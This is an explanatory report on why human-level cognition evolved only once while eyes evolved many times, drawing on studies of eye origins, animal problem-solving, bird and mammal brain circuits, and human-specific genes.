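# Why human-level cognition evolved only once while eyes evolved many times

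## The puzzle and the terms it needs

Human-level cognition is the capacity of living humans to learn language and to build on knowledge gathered over generations, with no known limit on subject. Biologists know of only one lineage that has it, the human one. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved independently perhaps 40 times. The contrast has long interested evolutionary biologists, and astronomers too, because it bears on how often a planet with life should produce a species able to build a radio telescope. People also draw on it in arguments about how hard artificial intelligence is to build.

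### The argument

A classic statement of the puzzle appears in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), an exchange between an evolutionary biologist and an astronomer about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Mayr observed that adaptations which selection favours, such as eyes or the ability to give off light, originate scores of times independently, and that high intelligence originated only once. Sagan's view was that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid, and he saw an overall trend toward intelligence in the fossil record. Taken together, the two positions yield an argument in three steps:

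1. Human-level cognition gave its bearers an enormous advantage.
2. A trait that gives an enormous advantage should spread through the species in which it appears, and other lineages should evolve it too.
3. Other lineages did not evolve human-level cognition, although many evolved eyes.

These statements sit badly together, so at least one of the first two needs correcting.

A trait is not puzzling just because it is unique. Every species has some feature that its closest living relatives lack, as Lineweaver (2007) points out in *Paleontological Tests* with the example of the elephant's trunk. A plot of nose length along the ancestry of elephants would rise steadily toward the present, but it would not show that animals in general tend to evolve longer noses. Humans who study the history of large brains have likewise picked out their own extreme trait. Cognition differs from trunks only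 if the first step of the argument holds, which is the claim that cognition would be useful to almost any animal, almost anywhere.

The usual evidence for that claim is the success of humans today, but this success reflects the finished trait and a long accumulation of knowledge. The advantage is much less clear for the period when the trait first arose. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence*, notes that people commonly credit intelligence with making humans one of the most abundant mammals on Earth, and that *Homo* species spread quickly over almost the whole world. But Arold also describes the human species in which the large brain arose as very thinly scattered, typically at about 10 individuals per 100 square kilometres. Mayr remarked that millions of other species get along fine without high intelligence.

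### Selection, fitness, lineage and convergence

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common over generations because their carriers leave more surviving offspring. Suppose some dandelions on a lawn flower close to the ground and others flower on tall stems, and the plants inherit this difference. Weekly mowing cuts off the tall flowers before they can set seed. After some years, most of the dandelions will be low ones, although nobody bred them and no single plant changed its height.

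Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, compared with others in the same population. If a low dandelion leaves eleven surviving offspring on average and a tall one leaves ten, the low one's fitness is 10% higher. In an unmown meadow, where long grass shades the ground, the same low plant might well have the lower fitness. Whether a trait is an advantage therefore depends on the setting, so we have to ask which animals Sagan's maxim about being smart applies to, and how they live.

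A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, such as a grandmother, her daughter and her granddaughter. Two cousins belong to separate lineages that meet at their shared grandparents. The human and chimpanzee lineages also meet at shared ancestors, but many more generations back.

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Birds and bats, for example, each evolved flight on their own rather than inheriting it from a shared flying ancestor. An article in The Conversation lists Australian marsupial counterparts of the wolf, the mole, the anteater and the flying squirrel, although marsupials are a separate lineage from those mammals. No marsupial counterpart of a human evolved in Australia.

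This report also distinguishes origins from improvements. An origin is the first appearance of a trait in a lineage, and an improvement is a later refinement of that trait. National Geographic's *Eyes, Part One* describes a molecule that already served another purpose in the body and happened to have physical properties suited to the eye. Its first use in the eye was part of the origin of a new trait. Selection later favoured mutations that made the molecule work better there, and those were improvements. Sometimes gene duplication also helped, because one copy of the gene could adapt to the eye while the other kept serving the old purpose.

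### A short timeline

- First animals: the oldest unambiguous animal fossils large enough to see with the naked eye are about 574 million years old, according to *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*. Chemical traces in older rocks suggest that sponges existed at least 75 million years before that. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, arrive at a later date from genetic differences and revised fossil dates. They put the origin of animals in the early part of the Ediacaran, the period that began about 635 million years ago. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* gives the same early Ediacaran date for sponges, which is hard to square with sponge chemicals in rocks from before it.
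- First eyes: trilobites, extinct sea animals related to insects and crabs, had elaborate compound eyes from their appearance about 523 million years ago, as Schoenemann, Clarkson and colleagues (2021) report in *A 390 million-year-old hyper-compound eye in Devonian phacopid trilobites*. The earliest trilobite in which researchers could make out the separate visual units of such an eye comes from Estonia and is about 520 million years old, according to *Points of view in understanding trilobite eyes*. Simpler eyes are presumably older still.
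- The human–chimpanzee split: *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates it to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago.
- *Homo sapiens*: about 300,000 years ago, the date that Mayr gave for the elaboration of the species' cortex, the outer layer of the brain.

On these dates, elaborate eyes appeared some 50 million years after the first clear animal fossils, and *Homo sapiens* appeared more than 500 million years after the eyes. The human line has been separate for roughly the last 1% of the time since those first fossils. Eyes have had half a billion years to arise again, while a second human-level species has had only 300,000 years since the first. This difference explains why no such species has evolved since ours, but not why none evolved earlier, when many animals already had brains and usable limbs. Arold mentions small, birdlike dinosaurs that had a grasping hand with an opposable digit.

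### Origin, spread and improvement

The question of why human intelligence did not evolve more often could be about origin, spread or improvement. Origin is about how many lineages develop a trait that their ancestors lacked. Spread is about how readily a trait becomes common within a species once a few members have it. Improvement is about how often later changes make an existing trait work better. A trait can rate high on one of these measures and low on another.

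Natural selection affects a trait's spread more directly than its origin, because it acts only on differences that already exist. Mowing gives low dandelions an advantage, but it does not produce the first low dandelion. The size of a trait's advantage therefore helps predict how fast it will spread much more than how often it will appear. Selection can affect origins only through intermediate steps. When a trait takes many changes to assemble, selection helps it along if each change is useful by itself. Such a trait could be hugely valuable when complete and still almost never begin to evolve.

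The second step of the puzzle combines spread and origin, which have to be considered separately for human cognition. The capacity clearly spread within our species, because every living human population has it. But it did not originate again in another lineage, and no advantage, however large, guarantees another origin.

A similar mistake is to compare the improvements of one trait with the origin of another, as people often do when they say that vision improved many times but human cognition arose only once. Trilobites alone provide many examples of improvement. Their compound eyes adapted to different habitats and predators over 252 million years, according to *The median eyes of trilobites*, and one suborder ended up with fewer, larger lenses, often set half a lens's width apart. All these changes could have followed a single origin. If they count for eyes, comparable changes must count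 for cognition, and the human total is more than one. Mayr dated the start of brain elaboration in the human line to a little under 3 million years ago, which leaves more than two million years of further change before the cortex of *Homo sapiens*.

The fair comparison counts origins on both sides, which gives perhaps 40 for eyes against one for human-level cognition. The gap is still large, but its size depends on how broadly each trait is defined. The camera eye, the lens-and-chamber design that humans share with octopuses, evolved at least seven times and the compound eye at least four, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Eyes to See*. Not every group of animals with eyes represents a separate origin. Insects and crustaceans probably inherited theirs from a common ancestor, as *Insights into the 400 million-year-old eyes of giant sea scorpions* notes. The count for cognition also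 depends on the definition. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that complex neural circuits probably arose separately in birds and in mammals. Comparing camera eyes with complex neural circuits would give at least seven origins against at least two, a gap too small to be much of a puzzle.

Lineweaver questions how independent the many origins of eyes were. The common ancestor of the animals that evolved them almost certainly had some sort of proto-eyes, and it passed on the same light-sensitive proteins and the same genes for building a head. He roughly estimates that these lineages have been separate for about 500 million of some 4,000 million years, or 12% of their history. On this view, many lineages evolved eyes by repeating only the last steps from a shared starting point. To make the same comparison for cognition, we would need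 to know how many lineages were ever equally close to evolving the human kind, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### What "human-level" has to mean

Whether human-level cognition evolved only once depends on how we define it. If tool use, problem-solving or social learning is enough to qualify, it evolved more than once. Mills and colleagues observe that nearly every ability behind human technology also exists in some other lineage, including communication and the passing of learned behaviour from one generation to the next.

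Defining human-level cognition by achievements makes the opposite mistake. Lineweaver defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build and operate radio telescopes, which suits astronomers because they can search for it with their own telescopes. Mayr, however, counted at least 20 civilisations in the last 10,000 years, only one of which developed the technology to send signals into space. Nearly all the humans who ever lived would fail a test based on what people had actually built. Their minds were no less capable, but they were born before the necessary knowledge had accumulated.

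Human-level cognition therefore has to be defined as an open-ended capacity, in any subject, to learn from others, add something, and pass on the result. *The Cosmic Zoo* makes a similar distinction between technology and tool use. Human technology is designed and taught, some people specialise in making things for others, and it runs on power from outside the body. No other living species meets that standard.

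Extinct relatives make it harder to establish that human-level cognition evolved only once. Several other *Homo* species made tools, and *The Cosmic Zoo* accepts that some of them, including Neanderthals, could probably control fire. Even if Neanderthals had the full capacity, it might still have evolved only once, because they and modern humans could have inherited it from a common ancestor. There would be two origins only if each lineage had crossed the threshold separately after they split. "Once" therefore refers to lineages in which the capacity arose, so finding a second species with it would not necessarily make the claim false. The claim can be defended if it is limited to what biologists know, which is that the open-ended capacity appeared in one lineage, within *Homo*.

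### The candidate explanations

There are five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. First, a slightly better mind may have brought its owner no extra offspring. Arold even hypothesizes that human intelligence is a handicap under most conditions. Second, a better brain may have needed too much energy. Mayr gives the brain's high energy needs as the reason even modest intelligence is found only in warm-blooded animals. Third, there may be a start-up problem, because the ability to build on other people's knowledge is of little use when there is little knowledge, and knowledge doesn't accumulate until the ability exists. Fourth, the trait may simply be improbable. The biologist E. O. Wilson attributed its single occurrence to the "extreme improbability of the preadaptations", the earlier adaptations it depends on, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Universality of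 Preadaptation for the Human Condition*. Fifth, there may be pre-emption, where the first lineage to gain the trait stops others from gaining it or removes those that have.

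## Why eyes evolved many times

The figure of 40 origins comes from a 1977 survey of the animal kingdom by the zoologist Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr, who later debated Sagan. They concluded that light-sensing organs had arisen independently at least 40 times and possibly as many as 65. The lower number includes pigmented spots that register only where light comes from, though later writers, including Mills and colleagues, give it as a count of image-forming eyes. *Evolving eyes* (Fernald, 2004) gives a stricter count by phylum, the largest grouping within the animal kingdom. Of about 33 phyla, a third have no specialised organ for detecting light, a third have light-sensitive organs of some kind, and the rest have what most people would call eyes. Image-forming eyes evolved in only six phyla, but those six contain about 96% of known living species.

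Eyes can originate several times within one phylum, which is how the camera eye can have at least seven origins and the compound eye at least four. These smaller counts are of designs, and a new design can evolve in a lineage that already has eyes. *EyeVolve*, a computer model of eye development, draws on evidence that some insect larvae, whose ancestors could already see, acquired camera-type eyes by enlarging one unit of a compound eye or by fusing several.

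### How biologists count origins

Biologists use family trees to infer how many times eyes evolved. Suppose two sighted species sit on distant branches of a tree, and all the branches between them hold eyeless species. Either eyes evolved twice, or they evolved once and then disappeared from every branch in between. The more losses a single origin would require, the less likely it is.

Picciani, Kerlin and colleagues (2018), in *Prolific Origination of Eyes in Cnidaria with Co-option of Non-visual Opsins*, applied this reasoning to the cnidarians, the phylum of jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. They used DNA to build an evolutionary tree of 1,102 species, recorded which species have eyes, and estimated whether the ancestor at each branching point had them. They counted any patch of light-sensitive cells next to pigment cells as an eye. The pigment blocks light from one side, which makes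 the patch sensitive to the light's direction.

The method that assumes the fewest changes gave 10 to 16 origins. A statistical method gave 13, which the team reduced to eight by merging doubtful cases. Salvini-Plawen and Mayr, working from anatomy without a detailed tree of the phylum, had already proposed five of those eight. A more recent review, *Deep Diversity*, puts the number at nine or more. If other phyla yielded similar increases, 40 would be too low a count for light-sensing organs in general, though most of the additions might be simple eyespots.

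### From a flat patch to a lens

A large number of origins would be surprising if each one needed a rare accident. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long the change would take if it needed no accident at all, only a long series of slight improvements. Their starting point was a flat patch with a transparent protective layer on top, a layer of light-sensitive cells in the middle and a layer of dark pigment underneath. The route from there to a camera eye runs as follows:

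1. The patch sinks into a pit. The walls now shade some of the cells from light on one side, so different cells respond to light from different directions.
2. The rim of the pit grows inward and narrows the opening. As in a pinhole camera, the image becomes sharper, but it also becomes dimmer.
3. Protein builds up in the transparent material at the opening, which begins to bend light. The dense region gradually becomes a round lens that focuses an image on the cells behind it.

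Nilsson and Pelger divided this route into steps that each changed one measurement, such as a length or a protein density, by 1%. They required every step to improve the spatial detail the eye could detect, which they calculated from optics. The whole route took 1,829 steps.

To turn steps into generations, they assumed that selection would change a measurement by only 0.005% per generation. At that rate a pit one millimetre deep gains a twenty-thousandth of a millimetre from one generation to the next. Strung together as if they all affected a single measurement, 1,829 increases of 1% multiply it by 1.01 to the power 1,829, or about 80 million. The number of generations, *n*, is whatever makes 1.00005 to the power *n* equally large:

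*n* = 1,829 × ln(1.01) ÷ ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000

Each 1% step takes about 199 generations. For a small sea animal that breeds once a year, the complete change to a lens eye would take less than 400,000 years. That change could happen more than a thousand times in succession in the half-billion years since the first trilobites. Even if the true rate were ten times slower, it would take less than four million years.

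*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, although people often describe it as a simulation. No virtual animals competed or reproduced. The calculation assumes that selection always favours more spatial detail, that suitable variation keeps turning up, that working light-sensitive cells exist at the outset, and that the nervous system can use each improvement in the signal. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes later tests in which the result held up, but warns that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and that a better estimate would include the nerve circuits behind it. The figure of 364,000 generations is therefore an estimate of the time needed to shape an eye once its materials exist.

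### Recent origins in chitons

Chitons provide a rough check on this figure. These molluscs have eight overlapping shell plates containing tiny sense organs called aesthetes, which respond to light but do not provide vision. Varney, Speiser and colleagues, in *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems* (2024), built the most complete family tree of chitons so far and found that vision evolved four separate times within the group. Chitons in two of these lineages have thousands of eyespots, each a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, while those in the other two have hundreds of larger eyes with lenses made of shell material.

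Eyespots appeared in the genus *Chiton* within seven million years. That is the longest the change could have taken, because an evolutionary tree dates only the branching points before and after it. In Nilsson and Pelger's model, a lens eye evolves in 364,000 generations. That would be about 1.1 million years if chitons breed at about three years of age (Varney and colleagues give two million). The figures are compatible, but the comparison is loose because an eyespot is much simpler than a lens eye.

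The chitons' lensed eyes are the youngest camera-type eyes known. One set evolved 250 to 200 million years ago and the other 150 to 100 million years ago, whereas the camera eyes of vertebrates are at least 500 million years old. Other animals had been able to see for hundreds of millions of years by then, so pre-emption, one candidate explanation for the single origin of human-level cognition, evidently did not prevent chitons from evolving eyes of their own.

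The number of slits in a chiton's shell plates, a feature otherwise unrelated to vision, seems to have determined which kind of vision its lineage could evolve. Nerves leave the plates through these slits, which are at the edges. Every species with eyespots that Varney and colleagues examined has at least 14 slits in its front plate, while most species with lensed eyes have ten or fewer. In *Chiton* and its relatives, the extra slits evolved before the eyespots. Speiser had expected aesthetes to evolve into eyespots and then into lensed eyes, but he told Quanta Magazine that "there are multiple paths toward vision" (*Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past*, 2024). A trait that can evolve by several routes has more chances to arise, even when a lineage's history rules out some of those routes.

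### Evolving eyes in a computer

*What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young, Nilsson and colleagues, 2025) simulated the evolution of eyes. Its artificial animals each began with one eye that had one light receptor. Mutations could add receptors, add eyes or move the eyes around the body. Each animal then learned by trial and error to use its eyes, and the next generation inherited the designs of the best performers.

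The kind of eyes that evolved depended on the task. After 50 generations, simulated animals that had to get through a maze quickly had seven small eyes spread around the body, each with four receptors. Animals that had to tell food from similar-looking poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The team ran both experiments five times with different random starts. The maze eyes resembled those of strepsipterans, an unusual group of insects, more than ordinary compound eyes, and Tiwary and colleagues suggest that the simulation left out some effects that make compound eyes successful.

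In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of receptors and let only the pupil change. It shrank almost to a pinhole, and performance levelled off because the image was too dark. They then let mutations alter a piece of light-bending material in front of the pupil. The first random shapes made the animals perform worse. Within 20 generations, slightly convex shapes appeared, followed by well-focused lenses that let the pupil open again without blurring the image.

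This result supports the last stage of Nilsson and Pelger's route and shows that selection for finding food can produce good optics without directly rewarding sharpness. It is much weaker evidence of how easily eyes originate in nature, because in the simulation a single mutation could add an entire eye, and every animal came with a learning network that could use it. Tiwary and colleagues also found that a larger network helped only if the eyes became sharper too. In a living lineage, both the network and the eyes would have to evolve.

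### Colour vision and repeated improvement

Vision kept changing after animals could first see, and colour vision is the best-documented case. An animal distinguishes colours by comparing receptors that respond to different wavelengths. The wavelength depends on the receptor's opsin, the protein that catches light in animal eyes. *Molecular palaeontology illuminates the evolution of ecdysozoan vision* reports only two known origins of colour vision, one in vertebrates and one in arthropods, the phylum that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. In early arthropods, gene duplications increased the number of opsins over 35 to 71 million years.

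Improvements and losses in vision were more common than new origins of eyes. Early vertebrates had four-colour vision around 518 million years ago, according to *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024). Early mammals were reduced to two-colour vision, and some primates later regained three-colour vision.

Some primates evolved three-colour vision through gene duplication. In an ancestor of African and Asian monkeys, apes and humans, a copying error left two copies of an opsin gene on the X chromosome. Mutations then tuned the copies to different wavelengths. Most monkeys in the Americas have only one copy of this gene on each X chromosome, but the gene comes in several versions. A female has two X chromosomes, so she may carry two versions and see three colours, while a male has one and sees two. In howler monkeys, however, a separate duplication put two versions on the same chromosome, so both sexes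 see three colours.

It is less certain why seeing a third colour was useful. Fernald cites a comparison of eight groups of primates which suggests that three-colour vision evolved where eating leaves was critical. Howlers eat many leaves, but eight groups is a small sample for establishing a cause. In any case, the duplication added a receptor type to a visual system that already worked, so it was an improvement rather than another origin of eyes.

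### Shared parts, separate assembly

Good evidence supports Lineweaver's doubt about how independently eyes evolved. All animal eyes use opsins. Many also depend on PAX6, a gene that switches other genes on and off during development. In 1995 experimenters activated this gene in the wrong parts of developing fruit flies, and eyes grew there. Others got a similar result in vertebrates. Some biologists began to call PAX6 a master control gene for eyes, and some argued that all eyes descend from a single ancestral eye.

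The master-gene idea did not last. As Fernald explains, a fruit fly needs a whole set of regulatory genes to make an eye. Losing any one of them removes or greatly reduces the eye, and nearly any of them can trigger an extra eye under the right conditions. Genes from the same set also help to build muscle, kidneys and the inner ear. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, adds that PAX6 becomes active repeatedly as an embryo develops, so its original role may have been to specify a nervous system or a single light-sensitive cell. Two lineages could have inherited the gene in that role and later begun using it in eyes independently, which biologists call co-option. The extra eyes on fruit flies, which some took as proof of common descent, also show how readily an existing genetic programme can start up in a new place.

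Anatomical differences support the view that eyes were assembled separately in different lineages. Squid and fish eyes look alike, but a squid's eye forms from folds of skin, while a fish's retina grows out of the developing brain. The layers of their retinas are in opposite orders. Their light-sensitive cells differ in structure, and light shifts the cells' electrical charge in opposite directions. Their lenses also contain different materials. Squid lenses consist almost entirely of an enzyme that has another function elsewhere in the body, and the lenses of crocodiles and some birds contain large amounts of a different enzyme. A lens can be made from almost any protein that is transparent and packed more densely toward the centre.

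Jellyfish allow a more direct test, because the two hypotheses predict different family trees for the opsins. If jellyfish eyes had a single origin followed by many losses, the opsins in those eyes should all be close relatives. Picciani and colleagues compared the opsins from two kinds of lensed eye, one in box jellyfish and one in a small jellyfish called *Cladonema*, and found that they were distant relatives, each descended from opsins that worked outside eyes. The two animals also use different members of the PAX gene family to build their eyes. The team could apply the opsin test to only two of its eight proposed origins. The evidence for the other six comes from the species tree and, for most of them, anatomy.

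The parts of the eye were in use long before eyes evolved. Eyeless cnidarians use light to time their spawning and guide their feeding. *Light modulated cnidocyte discharge predates the origins of eyes in Cnidaria* traces one such use, the control of stinging cells by light, to before any jellyfish had eyes.

So eyes evolved independently, but from components that animals already had. Their forty origins are good evidence that animals with opsins and nerve cells could readily evolve eyes, but not that opsins themselves evolved easily. Nilsson concludes that animal opsins arose early in animal history, after sponges had branched off, and that they have no apparent relation to the light-sensitive proteins of bacteria and algae. If so, animals acquired the basic ingredient of sight only once.

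### Why vision was easy to evolve

Inherited parts do not fully explain why eyes evolved so often, since many lineages have those parts but never evolved eyes. *Nematostella vectensis exemplifies the exceptional expansion and diversity of opsins* describes a sea anemone with 29 opsins and no eyes. Vision seems to evolve readily when four conditions hold together: each step is useful immediately, the benefit goes to the animal that has the new feature, the feature is useful even if no other animal has it, and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

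Eyes meet the requirement of immediate benefit because every grade of vision is useful. A cell that registers only brightness can set a daily rhythm or detect a passing shadow. A little pigment beside the cell lets an animal swim toward or away from light. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* steers with eyes that amount to two pixels, according to *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation*. The paper suggests that the first image any animal saw may have been a dark field below and a bright one above. *The Evolution of Visual Roles* (Nilsson, 2022) likewise argues that the earliest images made animals better at finding a suitable place and staying in it, which they already did with a single light channel. Pursuing prey and recognising other animals came later, with sharper eyes.

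Living molluscs still use many of the intermediate designs. *Do you see what I see?*, a study of a clam's eyes, lists pit eyes in some clams and snails and pinhole eyes in the nautilus and the giant clam. These animals survive with eyes that resemble early stages of Nilsson and Pelger's route, so a lineage can evolve a lens without passing through useless forms. Performance dropped when Tiwary and colleagues introduced random lenses, but a lens that develops gradually from a slight thickening of clear tissue avoids this drop.

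The benefit of sight also goes to the animal that sees. If a mutation deepens a snail's eye pit and the snail notices an approaching fish slightly sooner, it escapes and leaves more offspring, while its neighbours gain little or nothing. Nilsson stresses that a sense can raise fitness only through the responses it triggers, so the snail must be able to do something about the fish, even if it can only pull into its shell. This may be why, among cnidarians, only species with a free-swimming jellyfish stage have eyes. A sea anemone stays fixed to its rock, so it has less use for knowing where something is.

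Sight is also useful to an animal even if no others have it. Light reflects from rocks, food and predators whether or not other animals can see, so the first animal in a blind population to detect a shadow benefits as much as the thousandth. Some later uses of vision, such as mating displays, work only if another animal can see them, but these could build on eyes that were already useful for other reasons.

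An eye takes energy to build and run, though a small patch of receptors takes very little. Whether an eye is worth that energy depends on the surroundings. *Comparative Eye Anatomy of Pectinidae, Propeamussiidae, and Entoliidae* (Audino, Mattiolo and Serb, 2026) examined 15 species, living from sunlit shallows to the deep sea, of scallops and their relatives, which have rows of small mirror eyes along the edge of the shell. Species in dim water invested less in their eyes, but the eyes they kept were more sensitive to light.

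## What changed between apes and humans

Eyes evolved many times partly because so many animals already had the parts. Many of the abilities behind human cognition are widespread too. Crows, octopuses and elephants can solve problems that are new to them, and their lineages separated from ours long before apes existed.

### Problem-solving far from the human line

New Caledonian crows, which probe for food with sticks in the wild, are the best-studied case. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) showed eight wild-caught birds a transparent box with food on a track inside. The crows pushed the food out with a long rod. The researchers then replaced the rod with pieces that were each too short to reach the food, such as the barrels and plungers of small syringes. Within six minutes of handling the pieces, four of the eight crows had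 pushed a thin piece into a hollow one and used the longer tool to get the food.

The four birds mostly built such tools when they needed them. They started with a joined tool in 79% of trials when the food was far away and in 29% when a single piece would reach it, though the difference was statistically significant for only two birds. One crow, Mango, later made tools from three and four pieces, which von Bayern and colleagues believe no one had documented in a non-human animal before. In the classic case from apes, a chimpanzee called Sultan handled two pieces of bamboo for over an hour before he joined them, and he had seen a person poke a finger into the hollow end.

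It is harder to tell what goes on in a crow's mind. In 2002 a captive crow called Betty became famous for bending garden wire into hooks, apparently as a spontaneous invention. But wild crows also bent their tools in field experiments (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016, *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*), so Betty may have adapted a habit of her species. Joining syringe parts is further from anything crows do in the wild, but von Bayern and colleagues still call the underlying mental process "opaque". It is also uncertain whether the species is unusually clever at anything besides tools, according to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*.

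Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Mills and colleagues point out that their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, gave seven octopuses an L-shaped container of food that would fit through a tight hole only if the animal levered it around the corner. An octopus's instinct is to grab and pull, which did not work. All seven learned to get the container through, although one needed 24 days of trials for the first version. When the researchers later turned the container to a random position each time, six of the seven reached an 80% success rate on the first day. But octopuses vary a good deal. In *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses*, only three of nine learned to unscrew a cap to reach a shrimp.

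*Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder, Galloway and colleagues, 2011) describes a seven-year-old male elephant who was shown food hung out of his reach. Without trial and error, he rolled a large plastic cube under the food and stood on the cube. This is a single animal, but it suggests that elephants, like crows and octopuses, can find new uses for objects.

### Whether bird and mammal brains evolved separately

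Octopuses must have evolved their problem-solving independently of vertebrates, since the last common ancestor of the two was a tiny worm that is unlikely to have had much of it. It is less clear whether birds and mammals evolved theirs independently of each other. Their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago, might already have had the necessary brain circuits.

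Mammals reason with the neocortex, a sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and much of their forebrain consists of clumps of neurons, many of them in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the wiring of the DVR and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a shared ancestor. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different regions, and concluded that they had evolved separately. According to Quanta Magazine, each camp kept to its own method until three papers appeared in the journal *Science* in February 2025.

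*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, reports the most direct test, a comparison of chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, sensory information passes through a chain of three kinds of neuron: one receives the signal, another combines it with other signals, and the last sends the result to the rest of the brain. The team injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed cells to work out the order in which these neurons appeared. They also measured gene activity in thousands of individual cells.

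The finished circuits looked alike but developed differently. The receiving neurons formed first in the chick's DVR, but after other neurons in the mouse. In the mouse, the last neurons to form became the ones that combine signals, but the last to form in the chick's DVR were not part of the circuit. The chick and mouse neurons also came from different regions of the embryonic pallium, the part of the forebrain that all vertebrates share. Geckos have one circuit that develops like the mouse's and another that develops like the chick's.

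This is evidence of separate evolution only if inherited circuits keep developing in the same way. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had some support for that assumption, because the same dating technique had shown that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, forms in the same order in several of these animal groups. The second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, weakens the assumption. It compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles, and found that neurons from two different regions of the bird forebrain become more alike in their gene activity late in development, so a neuron's place of origin does not fully predict what it will become.

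The same comparison showed that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged in most regions outside the hippocampus. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, by a third team, used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes switch on. It also found that inhibitory neurons matched closely, and that the excitatory neurons of one bird region resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

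These teams did not measure intelligence, and they studied chickens rather than crows. The experts Quanta Magazine consulted disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth, and *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* still describes the rival models of forebrain evolution as unresolved. As with eyes, separate lineages most likely assembled inherited cell types in their own ways. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a member of Rueda-Alaña's team, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

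If that answer is right, birds, mammals and octopuses each evolved flexible problem-solving independently. The change that happened only once must then have come late, somewhere between an ape's mind and a human one.

### A larger brain on the primate plan

The most obvious physical change in the human line is a larger brain. Brain volume roughly tripled over the past three million years, from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an early relative whose brain was no larger than an ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

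Brain volume cannot fully explain human cognition, because elephants and whales have larger brains than humans. A common correction is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the human quotient as seven relative to other mammals and three relative to other primates. But the quotient is a poor guide to cognitive ability. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas but less cognitive ability.

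Neuron counts are a better basis for comparing brains than size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method that turns brain tissue into a uniform soup, so that researchers can count the cell nuclei in a small sample and calculate the total. *The human brain in numbers* (2009) reports an average of about 86 billion neurons in the adult male human brain, with about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a large rodent brain has fewer neurons than its size suggests. In primates, neurons are about the same size in small and large brains, and the human total is close to the number expected for a primate brain of that volume.

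This also helps explain the elephant and the crow. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues later counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but about 98% of them were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion in the cortex. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

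However, some parts of the human brain are enlarged more than others relative to a monkey's. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) cites measurements of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. A macaque's is about half the size of a human's, while the macaque's other visual areas, which also contribute to attention, working memory and handling numbers, are only 14% of the size of ours. This unevenness may be normal for primates, since the primary visual cortex generally takes up a smaller share of the brain in larger-brained species. On the evidence so far, the human brain looks like a very large primate brain rather than a new kind of organ.

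### Genes that only the human line has

Part of the growth probably came from extra copies of genes. One of them, ARHGAP11B, arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (Florio, Albert and colleagues, 2015) reports what happened when the gene was switched on in mouse embryos. Progenitors, the cells that divide to produce neurons, multiplied, and in about half the cases the normally smooth mouse cortex developed folds. In 2016, members of the same group showed that this effect comes from a change in a single letter of the gene's DNA.

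Marmosets, small monkeys with almost smooth brains, are a closer model for a human ancestor than mice are. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset* (Heide, Haffner and colleagues, 2020) describes marmoset foetuses given the gene. They had a larger neocortex, with folds that marmosets normally lack. The team ended the pregnancies before birth, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

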